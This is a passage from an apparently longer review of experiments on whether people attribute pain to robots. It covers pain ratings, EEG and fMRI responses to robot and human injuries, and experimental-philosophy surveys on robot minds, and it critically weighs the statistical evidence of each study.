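The researchers conclude that the same physical harm seems to cause more suffering when a human inflicts it. However, both averages combine the kick with the rescue, and the paper doesn't give separate averages for each. The difference might come mostly from the kick, but it might also come from the rescue, for example if people thought a robot would be better at helping. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't predicted this result, so it needs repeating.

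Swiderska and Küster speculate that the harm-made mind may work in reverse here, so that harm from something with less of a mind carries less moral weight and seems to hurt less. But this is hard to explain with dyadic morality, which connects the wrongdoer's role with the ability to intend and act. Participants rated the robot and the human about equally able to plan and act, and thought their behaviour equally intentional and equally wrong. They rated the human clearly higher on experience, the capacity to feel, with an average of 5.32 against 2.91 for the robot. It isn't obvious why a kick should hurt more because the person kicking has feelings. People may instead have assumed that a human kicks harder or means something more hurtful by it.

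The Ankara animations are also hard to explain with dyadic morality, because participants rated pain no higher when a person caused it than when an object did. The theory predicts higher ratings when a person causes the pain, at least if the person acts on purpose, but it isn't clear from the published abstract whether the person in the animations did.

According to Wieringa and colleagues, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) found in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* that repairing a broken robot led participants to attribute more mind to it, because it seemed more capable of joy. This happened only when participants took the helper's point of view, not a bystander's. Wieringa's participants were bystanders, so oiling George probably didn't raise his ratings, which would have made the effect of harming him look too small. Still, a version in which Dr Richardson does nothing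 to George would be a better comparison than one in which she oils him.

Wieringa later had people harm robots themselves. In a test described in Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. They may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant noise or guilt, neither of which requires believing that the robot is in pain. The university describes people as only "slightly more inclined" to believe that it is.

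### Does harm narrow the gap?

Ward's experiments don't show whether seeing a robot harmed narrows the gap between robots and humans. To narrow it, harm would have to raise the robot's rating by more than the human's. Harm raised the rating of George, a robot stabbed by a scientist, and lowered the rating of Sharon, an employee abused by her boss, but these events are too different for a fair comparison.

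The burned avatars allow a better comparison. Averaged over the taser and the flower, the burn raised the robot's perceived capacity for pain from 2.06 to 2.61 and the human's from 4.65 to 5.64. The gap therefore grew from about 2.6 points to 3.0, though this change could easily be chance. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a narrowing of about half a point to a widening of about 1.4 points. Even a half-point narrowing would leave about four-fifths of the original gap.

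The earlier photographs of needle and knife injuries, which showed no attacker, did not narrow the gap between humans and robots. The gap was still present in the suffocation videos, which did show an attacker.

Harm mostly raises robots' pain ratings slightly, from near the bottom of the scale. In Wieringa's second experiment, fewer people strongly disagreed that George could feel pain after reading about the abuse, but on average they still disagreed, even when he also had emotional abilities. Together, the abilities and the abuse raised his rating from 1.34 to 2.73, still below the scale's midpoint of 4.

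## Do brains and bodies respond to robot pain as they do to human pain?

A person may say that a robot felt almost nothing and still flinch when someone hits it. If people give low ratings partly because they would feel silly attributing pain to a machine, their brains and bodies might react more strongly than their answers suggest. According to a Gizmodo article on German research into robot abuse, one reason to scan participants is that they tend not to report emotional reactions to robots.

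So far, brain and body recordings haven't shown a reaction to robot pain that is missing from people's ratings. Observers do respond when someone hurts a robot, but the clearer differences between their responses to robots and to humans are mostly in the same direction as the differences in ratings. Where researchers found no difference, their experiments were too small or too insensitive to show that the responses were equal.

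A recording also isn't a secret pain rating, because it measures the observer's own response and is therefore closer to empathy.

Researchers have measured these responses in four ways. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It shows when the brain responds to within a few thousandths of a second, but only roughly where. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by a few seconds, so it shows where the brain responds much better than when. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, by shining light through the skull, but it reaches only the outer layer of the brain. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, shows how aroused they are but not whether they feel sympathy, fear or amusement.

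### Half a second after the knife

Suzuki and colleagues recorded EEG from the 15 students before asking them to rate the pain of the human and robot hands. Each student saw all 56 pictures eight times, for half a second each time. Averaging the recordings for each kind of picture removes most of the unrelated brain activity and leaves a wave with several peaks and dips.

The researchers were most interested in a peak called the P3, which they measured from 350 to 650 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Earlier studies had found that the P3 was larger when people saw someone in a painful situation, and that this difference shrank when they weren't paying attention to the pain. Suzuki and colleagues therefore treat it as a sign of controlled rather than automatic processing. They analysed its rising and falling halves separately.

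| Time after the picture appeared | Did painful pictures change the response? | Did the change depend on the hand? |
|---|---|---|
| 190–250 ms | Yes, averaged over both hands | No significant interaction |
| 300–350 ms | Only for the human hand | Yes (p < .001) |
| 350–500 ms (P3 rising) | Only for the human hand | Uncertain (p = .079) |
| 500–650 ms (P3 falling) | Yes, averaged over both hands | No significant interaction (p = .176) |

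Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people empathise with robots much as they do with humans in the falling half of the P3, but that this process starts more weakly for robots. They suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. They base this on an earlier study in which instructions to take another person's perspective affected only the rising half.

The evidence that the two halves differ is weak. In the rising half, pain had a significant effect for the human hand but not for the robot hand. The two effects may still be similar, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. The interaction, which tests the difference directly, is √(3.58 / 15) ≈ 0.49 standard deviations in the rising half and √(2.03 / 15) ≈ 0.37 in the falling half, measured in the same way as for the needle photographs. Neither is significant, because with 15 people the value must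 be above about 0.55.

The researchers ask readers to treat the result for the rising half with caution. If the true difference there is 0.49 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 35 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result for the falling half needs as much caution, because the data are compatible with a difference between human and robot hands of up to about 0.9 standard deviations.

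The clearest difference between the hands came slightly earlier, at 300 to 350 milliseconds, when the interaction was 1.22 standard deviations. Painful pictures reduced the response to the human hand but not to the robot hand. Suzuki and colleagues think this difference may reflect how unnatural it looks when a knife cuts a robot hand, which has little to do with empathy.

The similar responses in the falling half may also have come partly from the task. To keep the students attentive, the researchers added ten trials to each session that asked whether a picture was painful. The students couldn't predict when the question would come, so they had a reason to classify every picture. Someone who thinks a robot feels nothing would still classify a picture of a knife in its finger as "painful".

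When the same students rated the pictures afterwards, they thought painful accidents added less pain for the robot hand than for the human hand. The ratings may have been sensitive enough to detect a difference that the EEG didn't pick up, so the EEG result doesn't necessarily mean that their brains responded equally to both hands.

### A dinosaur that cries

In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed participants two videos of Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. In one, people treated it kindly, and in the other, they tortured it. The torture video increased participants' physiological arousal. They also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after it, and expressed concern for the robot.

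The participants' reported emotions matched their physical reactions, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that physical measures reveal feelings about robots that people are too embarrassed to report. It included no videos of a human victim, so it can't show whether participants would have reacted more strongly to one.

It also can't show what the participants were reacting to. The journalist Sophie Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* that 40 people took part, and that the robot made crying and choking noises during the abuse and purred when people were kind to it. Choking noises could make people sweat regardless of what they think is making the noise. A silent version of the videos would have helped separate the effect of the noise from that of the violence.

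Some of the participants had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand. This made no difference to their reactions.

The same group then scanned 14 people with fMRI while they watched someone treat a human, the robot or a box kindly or violently. The human's clothes, the robot and the box were all green. The box was useful because people can dislike watching violence even against an object. In the kind videos, someone petted, tickled and fed the robot and gave the human a massage, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*.

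Bushwick reports that the scans were similar when the human and the robot received affection, but that the abuse of the human caused more concern. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019) later summarised the experiment in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*. They locate the difference in the right putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps process emotion, which was more active during violence towards the human than towards the robot.

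Other papers describe the result differently. Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues (2021) write in *Can You Activate Me?* that violence towards a human and violence towards a robot produced no difference in areas of "emotional resonance". Chin and colleagues say in their introduction that the experiment found a difference for violence, but in their discussion they say it found none for either kind of treatment. Bushwick, Cross and Suzuki each report a stronger response to abuse of the human, which is probably correct.

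The similar response to affection is weaker evidence than it sounds because the study had only 14 participants. With a sample that small, even a single planned comparison would need a true difference of about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Brain scans involve many comparisons, so they usually need a larger difference.

### A week with Cozmo

People might respond less to a robot's pain than to a human's because most have spent almost no time with robots. Cross and colleagues tested this by scanning 26 students at Bangor University before and after they spent about a week with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a small screen for a face and arms like a forklift's.

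In the scanner, the students watched ten-second videos of Cozmo or an actress with wires attached to the head. A red light came on, and the robot or actress reacted as if an electric current were causing pain or pleasure, though no current was flowing in any of the videos. In one of the pain videos, Cozmo rolled backwards, tilted its eyes and raised its arms. The actress winced and clenched her teeth.

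The researchers wanted to know whether the brain uses the same mechanisms to respond to a human's pain and a robot's. Activity in the same region isn't enough to show this, because even a small region contains many cells, and different ones might respond to humans and robots. They therefore used repetition suppression, the tendency of brain cells to respond less when they have just responded to something similar. Seeing the actress in pain should weaken the response to Cozmo's pain in the next video if the same cells respond to both, but not if different cells do.

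Cross and colleagues preregistered a prediction that a week with Cozmo would make the two responses overlap more, and so increase the suppression from one target to the other. They looked for this change in seven regions of the "pain matrix", a set of brain areas that respond when people feel pain or see others in pain. To find these regions in each student, they showed a short Pixar film in which an alligator bites the main character.

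They found no increase in suppression. The students also felt no closer to the robot after the week, rating its overlap with themselves at 3 out of 7 both before and after. Their ratings of Cozmo's pain and pleasure did not increase either. Averaged over both emotions, the students rated Cozmo's reactions as less intense than the actress's, with medians of 2.6 and 3.9 on a scale where 5 was the most intense. In a pilot test with other people, Cozmo's most painful reaction had a median of 3.25 and the actress's 4.75.

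One explanation is that the week was too short, or that the students learned too little about Cozmo's pain. They spent an average of about three hours with the robot, and six of the 26 spent less than two, though leaving those six out didn't change the result. Most of the time they played games with it or watched it play. Only about 6 per cent of its behaviour was clearly negative, and none of it involved electric shocks.

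The experiment tested for a change, so it doesn't show whether the brain used different mechanisms for the human and the robot to begin with. Cross and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no comparison group that spent the week without a robot, and that a sample of this size could miss a subtle effect.

A second analysis found a small difference in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had hoped for. In the secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps to process touch and pain, activity increased less from the first scan to the second for Cozmo than for the actress (p = .01 on the left side and .02 on the right). But the researchers ran three tests in each of seven regions, and about one of those 21 tests would fall below .05 by chance. They say the result needs repeating.

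Across the whole brain, videos of Cozmo produced stronger responses than videos of the actress in several large areas involved in vision and movement. This doesn't necessarily mean the students felt more empathy for the robot, because they may have been working harder to make sense of an unfamiliar body or looking more closely.

### A recording that missed human pain too

Chin and colleagues measured brain activity with fNIRS, expecting a stronger response to human pain than to robot pain. They recorded from 20 places over the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while the 39 students looked at faces with and without a needle. The students saw each kind of face in blocks of five pictures, with 16 seconds of rest between blocks so that blood oxygen could settle.

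The recordings showed no significant difference between human and robot faces. However, they also showed none between faces with a needle and faces without one, even though the students had rated those faces differently. Because the recordings didn't detect a response to human pain, they can't show that the brain responds to robot pain in the same way.

There are several possible reasons for the lack of a response. Chin and colleagues did not record from the anterior insula or the anterior cingulate cortex, two of the areas that researchers most often link to seeing others in pain. The pictures were also subtle, and a needle in a calm face may look fake. The team adds that the many different faces may have made the responses too varied to reveal a pattern.

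Students who scored higher on the empathy questionnaire's distress scale had more brain activity at one place on the left when they saw a needle, and less when they didn't, for both humans and robots. At another place, students with higher scores responded more strongly to human pain only. This result appeared in just one of the two blood measures, and the researchers advise caution about it.

Both results could be due to chance. Chin and colleagues tested four questionnaire scales and two blood measures at 20 places, which makes 160 analyses. Each analysis can test three interactions with the questionnaire score (the kind of face, the needle, and both together), making 480 tests. They corrected for the number of places, using a threshold of .0025, but not for the number of scales. Even if empathy had no connection with brain activity, about one of the 480 tests would pass that threshold,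 and they reported two.

### A human face with a robot's identity

In most of these experiments, the robot and the human look different, so any difference in the brain's response might come from shape, colour or movement. *Do we empathize humanoid robots and humans in the same way?* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), cited by Chin and colleagues, largely avoids this problem. The researchers used EEG and fMRI while people looked at faces with painful or neutral expressions. Participants believed the faces belonged either to patients or to humanoid robots that look the same as people.

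Participants reported understanding and sharing the robots' pain less than the patients'. Believing that a face was a robot's also weakened the later part of the EEG response to a painful expression. In the fMRI scans, this belief reduced the response to pain in the left temporoparietal junction, an area near the back of the brain that is often active when people think about what others believe or feel.

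This is better evidence than the other experiments provide that knowing something is a robot can itself reduce the response to its pain. As with Pleo, people's reports were consistent with the researchers' measurements. Chin and colleagues note as a weakness that the study used only one humanoid robot and human faces from a single racial background.

Wu and colleagues also report that a robot identity inhibited a signal from the right side of the prefrontal cortex to the left temporoparietal junction, and a patient identity had the opposite effect. They call this signal causal, but such estimates normally come from fitting a model to the scans, not from switching one area off to see what happens to the other.

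### Does reflection correct an automatic reaction?

The results with robot identities seem to fit a popular explanation that people react automatically to a robot's pain and then correct themselves because they know it is a machine. Manzi and colleagues propose that this correction develops with experience. In their account, a robot that moves or suffers like a human triggers an automatic response on a first encounter. As people learn what the robot can and can't do, more deliberate processes begin to weaken or block that response.

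The experiments with repeated contact don't support the idea that people correct their responses to robot pain as they spend time with a robot. Ten minutes with Pleo did not change people's reactions to its torture, and the main analysis after a week with Cozmo found no change in either direction. The only hint of a correction is the smaller increase in somatosensory cortex activity.

In another version, the correction happens within a second of seeing the injury. If so, the brain should at first respond equally to a human's pain and a robot's, and the response to the robot should then weaken. Wu's weaker late response to robots fits this. Suzuki's results fit only in part. The response was similar for both hands at about 200 milliseconds and seemed weaker for the robot hand from 350 to 500 milliseconds, but the difference then disappeared. If reflection were suppressing the response, the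 difference should have grown.

Attention to a robot's emotions can also strengthen the brain's response. In *Brain Response to a Humanoid Robot*, a 2010 fMRI experiment, people watched a robot and humans express anger, joy and disgust. The robot's disgust produced less activity in the left anterior insula than human disgust did. But when people were told to attend to the emotion rather than the movement, part of the left frontal cortex responded more strongly to the robot, but not to human faces. The experiment didn't directly test the effect of considering whether a robot feels anything, since people can attend to its expression without doing so.

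The explanation also assumes that early responses are automatic and that knowledge affects only later ones. *Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism*, a series of six experiments about human suffering, gives reason to doubt this. Changing people's beliefs about how much another person was suffering affected the P2, a brain response that Suzuki's team measured at 140 to 190 milliseconds. If beliefs can act that early, the response to a robot may be weak from the start, so that knowledge never needs to correct it.

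A more general difficulty is that activity in a brain region doesn't identify the mental process behind it. Suppose that a region is active in 80 per cent of situations where people feel empathy, and that before seeing the scan a researcher thinks empathy is as likely as not. The probability of empathy after seeing activity then depends on how often the region is active without it. With two invented values for that, the calculation is:

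Active in 10 per cent of other situations: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

Active in 60 per cent of other situations: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

Activity in the pain matrix may not be specific to pain. Cross and colleagues point out that several of its regions respond to many kinds of striking events, whether or not they involve pain, so they could respond to the sight of someone strangling a toy dinosaur simply because it is striking. Activity in the prefrontal cortex is also ambiguous. It could mean that people are suppressing their sympathy, or that they are puzzled or concentrating.

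The pain ratings are weak evidence that people correct their first response to a robot's pain when they have time to reflect. The injury raised ratings less for the robot than for the human in Suzuki's experiment, which had no time limit, but not in Chin's, which did. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to credit the time limit, but a researcher could test its effect without a scanner by showing everyone the same injuries and randomly giving some people two seconds to answer and others a minute. If reflection lowers the pain people attribute to robots, having longer to answer should reduce the injury's effect on the robots' ratings but not the humans'.

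## Why do people think robots feel less pain?

Thinking longer about a robot's pain would lead people to rate it lower only if they have some reason to doubt it. They may think that a robot has the wrong kind of body, or that it can process information but not feel. They may see robots as an outgroup (a group they don't belong to) and take robots' pain less seriously. Or a robot may show fewer signs of pain. Under each explanation, a different change would raise the robot's rating.

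| Explanation | What should raise the robot's pain rating |
|---|---|
| Wrong body | Flesh, skin or a human brain |
| Information without feeling | Convincing people that it has feelings, whatever it is made of |
| Outgroup | Putting the robot on the observer's own side |
| Weak signs | Grimaces, cries and flinches as clear as a human's |

The best tests of the first two come from experimental philosophy, in which philosophers survey ordinary people about concepts philosophers argue over. In these surveys, philosophers mostly ask whether something feels pain at all, not how much.

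### A company and an enchanted chair

Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Pain, joy and seeing red are standard examples, while believing that two plus two is four usually isn't considered one. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) investigated whether people who have never studied philosophy make the same distinction. They asked people about a company, because a company can plan and decide but isn't made of the same stuff as a person.

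Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* describes a study in which participants rated ten sentences about "Acme Corp." from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about intending, wanting and knowing averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while those about states such as joy and excruciating pain averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. The word "feeling" also seemed to lower the ratings. Participants gave 6.1 to a sentence in which Acme "regrets" a decision, but only 2.8 to one in which it "is feeling regret".

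Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have the philosophers' concept of consciousness, and that they deny that companies are conscious in this sense because of what companies are made of. If people think about robots in the same way, we would expect them to accept that a robot plans but deny that it feels pain.

However, people seem willing to attribute feelings to things that aren't flesh and blood. Knobe and Prinz also described a chair to which a sorceress had given a mind, and asked whether it could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. This is weaker evidence about pain, because people might think the chair could feel sad without thinking it could feel pain.

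Sytsma and Machery object that a company also behaves differently from a person. It can't smile, laugh or wince, and that alone may make it sound odd to say that a company feels joy or pain. In their own survey, students rated "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" 1.2 and the sentence about excruciating pain 1.6. Eating a burrito has nothing to do with consciousness, so the pain sentence might also sound odd for an ordinary reason. Later researchers who matched the sentences more carefully did not find the difference between the two kinds of mental state. Sytsma and Machery recommend comparing things that behave in the same way.

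### Brains and processors

Bryce Huebner (2010) asked each participant about one character, either a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer's central processing unit. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the character felt pain and that he believed two plus two is four.

| Body | Brain or processor | Participants who agreed that he feels pain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Brain | 18 of 22 (82%) |
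| Human | Processor | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Robot | Brain | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Robot | Processor | 5 or 6 of 25 (20% or 24%) |

The numbers in the first and last rows are calculated from Huebner's test statistics. For example, he reports a chi-squared value of 24.36 for the ordinary human, which measures how unevenly the 22 people divided between agreeing, disagreeing and neither. Only a split of 18, 4 and 0 gives that value.

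Replacing either the body or the brain roughly halved the share of people who agreed that the character felt pain. The ordinary human differed significantly from each of the other three characters, who didn't differ significantly from one another. These results are good evidence for the body explanation and suggest that "body" includes both what is in the head and what is in the arms and legs.

People's judgments about belief seemed to depend less on the character's material than their judgments about pain did. Most people in all four groups agreed that the character believed two plus two is four, and the groups didn't differ significantly. This would be expected if people think robots can process information but not feel. But Huebner's test of whether the material mattered more for pain than for belief wasn't significant (p = .130), so the contrast is only suggestive.

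In a second experiment, Huebner asked about an emotion instead of pain. People attributed it less to the two characters with processors than to the ordinary human, but not significantly less to the robot with a human brain. Perhaps people think that a brain is enough for sadness or joy but that pain also needs a body that can hurt. That would also explain the results for the enchanted chair. But fewer than 30 people judged each character, so the difference between the pain and emotion results could be due to chance.

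The reasons people give also support the body explanation. Huebner reports that when Justin Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological.

The shape of the body may matter less than the material. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, showed each of 99 students a video of a robot chatting with a student. The robot was either the humanoid NAO or PeopleBot, which is taller and looks much less human. The students were more willing to apply human-like traits to PeopleBot. The researchers suspect that NAO, at less than two feet tall, seemed like a toy. They didn't ask about pain, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results from the morphed faces, where extra humanness made little difference until the face began to look like a real person's.

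### Seeing red without feeling pain

The most discussed experiment on robots is in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009). Participants read about either Jimmy, a simple robot, or Timmy, an ordinary student, in the same situations. In one story he picked a red box from among boxes of other colours, and in another he got an electric shock. Participants answered on a seven-point scale whether he saw red or felt pain.

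Philosophers usually class these two states as phenomenally conscious. If this grouping is as obvious as many of them believe, non-philosophers should also treat the states alike, and anyone who thinks a robot has no conscious experience should say it has neither. To test this, Sytsma and Machery compared 372 people who had studied philosophy at university with 231 who had little or no training in it.

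| Participants | Robot sees red | Robot feels pain | Human sees red | Human feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without philosophical training | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| With philosophical training | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |

People without training in philosophy said that the robot saw red but denied that it felt pain, and both average ratings differed significantly from the midpoint of 4. Their ratings for seeing red and feeling pain differed by about 1.4 standard deviations. (The appendix to *Two conceptions of subjective experience* gives 0.87, but this doesn't match the averages listed beside it.) Philosophers denied that the robot saw red or felt pain.

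Ordinary people don't seem to regard robots as mindless in general. The robot scored 0.83 points below the human for seeing red and 3.61 points below him for feeling pain, so whatever makes people doubt a robot's pain doesn't make them doubt that it sees.

Both groups thought the robot was more likely to see red than to feel pain, though they disagreed about whether it saw red. The philosophers rated it about 0.8 standard deviations higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, and their average for seeing red was only half a point below the midpoint.

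Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people divide mental states by valence, or whether they feel pleasant or unpleasant. Pain always has a valence, while seeing red usually doesn't. On this view, people deny that robots have states that feel pleasant or unpleasant. This is a version of the idea that people attribute information to robots but not feeling, though it separates the two differently than philosophers do.

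Sytsma and Machery tested the idea with smells. People were neutral about whether the robot Jimmy could smell banana (4.11) or vomit (4.15), but they accepted that he could smell isoamyl acetate (5.31), an unfamiliar chemical. Sytsma and Machery argue that people think of familiar smells as pleasant or disgusting but have no feelings about a chemical they don't know. A simpler explanation is that "isoamyl acetate" sounds like something a laboratory instrument would detect. The chemical is largely responsible for the smell of bananas, so the name alone may have made the difference.

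Later experiments found that people's answers about what a robot smells or feels did not depend on valence. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* replaces the valence theory with what he calls the naive account. It starts from evidence that ordinary people think of both colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind, such as the red of a box or the pain in an injured foot. On this account, people think a robot with a camera can see red because the box is red whoever looks at it. They don't think the robot can feel pain in its metal arm, because they don't think there is any pain there to feel. If this is right, people's beliefs about the robot's body explain why they say it can see but not hurt, and they need no general theory about what robots can feel.

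### What do people mean by "see"?

All this assumes that people who agree that Jimmy sees red mean that he has a visual experience. They may only mean that he detects the colour, as an automatic door "sees" someone coming. Philosophers call this the ambiguity objection, which *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) discusses. If the objection is correct, people could have the philosophers' concept of consciousness. They would be denying that a robot has any experience, including pain, and accepting only that it takes in information.

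Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this by giving people other ways to describe what the robot did. Participants could tick any of several statements, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". For the robot, 28 per cent ticked "saw green", compared with 57 per cent for the human.

The human's result gives reason to doubt this apparently strong support for the objection. Timmy is an ordinary student who has just picked out a green box, yet over two-fifths of participants didn't tick that he saw green, and half didn't tick that he detected it. Sytsma suspected that the list itself was discouraging people from ticking these statements, and ran four more studies to test this. With more participants and no philosophers, 42 per cent ticked that the robot saw blue, the new target colour. When he changed the wording to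 "saw the blue box", to match the other statements, slightly more than half did. The share rose again when he put "saw" first in the list. When he removed "detected", a clear majority of those judging the robot ticked "saw".

The last change can be criticized because "detected" was the best alternative for people who thought that Jimmy only processed information. But they could still choose "located" or "identified", and most chose "saw" as well. Sytsma also points out that participants in the original experiment could explain their answers but didn't tend to say that they were only describing how the robot processed information.

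The original answers also count against the objection. If some people had taken "see" to mean detecting and others had taken it to mean experiencing, the answers should have formed two clusters, but they didn't. Nearly everyone could still have taken it to mean detecting. Even Sytsma's improved lists can't settle this, because ticking a box doesn't show what a person means by a word.

Fiala and colleagues also propose that people quickly classify something as an agent if it has a face or moves in a certain way, which inclines them to attribute all kinds of mental states to it, including pain. People then overrule this inclination when they think more carefully. Fiala and colleagues expected careful thought to make people reluctant to attribute any mental state to a robot, because of the common belief that robots have no feelings. Sytsma replies that this belief is only about pain and emotion,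 so it gives people no reason to deny that a robot sees. In a study he ran with Machery, people first did three puzzles, each with a tempting but wrong answer. Most of those who got at least one right still said that the robot saw blue.

Critics also argue that the experiments show what people think of robots, not how they classify mental states. This is a serious problem for philosophers of mind, who want to know whether consciousness is an obvious category, but it matters much less for research on pain attribution, which has to explain what people think of robots. People are much more reluctant to say that a robot feels pain than that it sees, whether or not they believe it really sees.

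### Are robots treated like an outgroup?

People sometimes fail to recognise pain in other humans too. In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Sharkey (2024) describes a robotic patient whose face shows pain when a medical trainee presses on its abdomen. The robot's developers suggest that practising on it could reduce racial and gender bias in recognising pain. In the study that Küster and Swiderska cite, Italians who saw Japanese disaster victims as machine-like were also playing down the victims' ability to feel, among other qualities. If people rate robots lower for similar reasons, they should attribute more pain to robots in their own group.

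Fraune's price-guessing game helps test whether outgroup bias is the reason, because every student had two robots as teammates and two as opponents. Students rated human opponents' pain about 0.3 points lower than human teammates' on the seven-point scale, a small difference in the direction outgroup bias predicts. They gave robot teammates softer noise than robot opponents, but rated the two groups' pain almost the same. The test isn't perfect, since students may still have seen a robot teammate mainly as a robot.

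The students who spent a week with Cozmo rated its pain no higher afterwards, even though getting to know members of an outgroup might also be expected to reduce the bias.

The comparison with human outgroups has a more basic problem, which is that people doubt whether a robot can feel pain at all. Someone who underestimates the pain of a patient of another race usually accepts that the patient can feel pain but misjudges how much. The patient can report the pain, and a doctor who doesn't listen may give too little pain relief. Low ratings of a robot's pain might also be correct, whereas there is no good reason to think that an injury hurts less because the injured person belongs to a different group.

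Outgroup bias also can't easily explain why people accept that Jimmy sees red. A general reluctance to credit robots with mental states should lower people's answers about both seeing red and feeling pain, and there is no obvious reason why dislike of robots would lead people to deny them pain in particular. Outgroup bias might widen the gap slightly among people who feel threatened by robots, but there is no evidence here that it creates the gap.

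### Weaker signs of pain

A robot that can't grimace, cry or bleed shows observers fewer signs of pain. This would explain why the flexible-faced Alice seemed to suffer slightly more than NAO, and why people rated the staggering Spot more like a human than like a wheeled robot. If so, the gap comes from the robots' design, and engineers could remove it by giving robots better faces and voices.

But people still attribute less pain to robots when robots and humans show the same signs of it. In Sytsma and Machery's stories, Jimmy the robot and Timmy the human behave identically, yet people rated Jimmy's pain 3.61 points lower. The humans in the needle photographs had faces as blank as the robots'. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the faces looked equally human, but people reported sharing the pain less when they believed the face belonged to a robot.

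Sytsma and Machery also tested the effect of a face. In a later version of the story, the robot Jimmy either had no face or had one with changing expressions on a computer monitor. Sytsma reports that people tended to deny that Jimmy felt pain in both cases. Participants only read about the face, though, and reading about an expression may be much less persuasive than seeing a grimace.

Signs of pain therefore seem to affect how much pain people see in a scene more than whether they think a robot can feel any. These signs can also become weaker evidence of pain when people know what causes them. Sharkey describes an argument by the philosopher Jilles Smids about a robot dog that acts as if it is in pain when someone hits it. Smids argues that the most likely explanation is that an engineer designed it to act that way, which isn't true of a real dog.

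### What scientists look for in animals

Scientists face a similar problem with animals, which can't report their pain either. They distinguish pain from nociception, the detection of something harmful and the reflexes that follow. A hand can pull back from a hot stove by reflex, but pain is the unpleasant experience. Sharkey discusses several sets of criteria for telling the two apart. One includes the following evidence:

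- areas of the brain involved in motivation, including learning and fear, process the harmful signal;
- the body reacts, for example with a faster heartbeat;
- the animal protects the injury, for instance by limping or licking it;
- painkillers or local anaesthetics reduce these effects.

Other researchers add that an animal may learn to give itself painkillers, avoid a place where it got hurt, or put up with something harmful to get something it wants.

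Experiments on trout show how the criteria work together. Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected some fish with bee venom and others with vinegar. For comparison, they injected a third group with harmless salt water and only handled a fourth. The fish that got venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress and reacted differently to changes in their tank, but behaved normally again after a dose of morphine. A reflex alone would not obviously change how a fish responds to something new. Critics still argue that nociception can explain the results and that a fish's brain can't support consciousness.

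Ordinary people's reasons overlap with these criteria. Saying "It's made of metal" is a crude way of asking whether something has a nervous system, and looking for a grimace is a crude way of looking for protective behaviour. But scientists also intervene, for example by giving a painkiller, and consider several kinds of evidence together, whereas participants in the robot experiments usually see one picture or read one story.

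Robots can already pass some of the behavioural tests. Sharkey describes a system that lets a robot arm pull back from a collision, and a NAO robot that learned to avoid a black object after the object hit its arm. She doesn't think this shows that they feel pain, because robots lack nervous systems and living bodies and there would be no point in giving them painkillers. An engineer could write a "painkiller" command that stopped the NAO from avoiding the object, but that would only show that the command worked.

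Pain may not require a nervous system. The criteria come from research on animals, which share an evolutionary history with humans, so it makes sense to look for a nervous system in a trout. Applying the same test to a machine assumes that nothing else could serve the same function. John Danaher, a philosopher whom Sharkey criticises, rejects that assumption and argues that a robot has moral status if it behaves roughly like a being that has it. Most participants in the experiments seem closer to Sharkey's view, because identical behaviour did not persuade them that Jimmy felt pain.

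### How the explanations fit together

The explanations can be true together because they affect different parts of the judgement. As a simplified model, suppose that people combine their confidence that a target can feel with the amount of pain that the scene suggests:

pain rating = confidence that the target can feel × pain suggested by the scene

Take invented values in which an injury suggests 60 points of pain, and an observer is certain that a human can feel but only 25 per cent confident that a robot can:

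H: 1 × 60 = 60

Robot: 0.25 × 60 = 15

Robot with a rigid face, so that the scene suggests only 40: 0.25 × 40 = 10

Beliefs about bodies and feelings change the first number, and expressions change the second. An outgroup bias could lower either. Under the model, an injury should also add less to the pain rating of something that people doubt can feel. Suzuki's results with photographs of hands fit this prediction.

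None of the four explanations predicts the offset in the needle photographs, since a face that nobody has touched shouldn't seem to be in pain, whatever it is made of. The moods people saw in the untouched faces are a more likely cause.

People are also less consistent than the model implies. Viewers of the suffocation videos tended to deny that NAO could feel but still agreed that it seemed to suffer. When people watch a robot struggle, they apparently rely more on what they see and less on what they believe about machines.

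## Does attributing pain to robots lead people to care about them?

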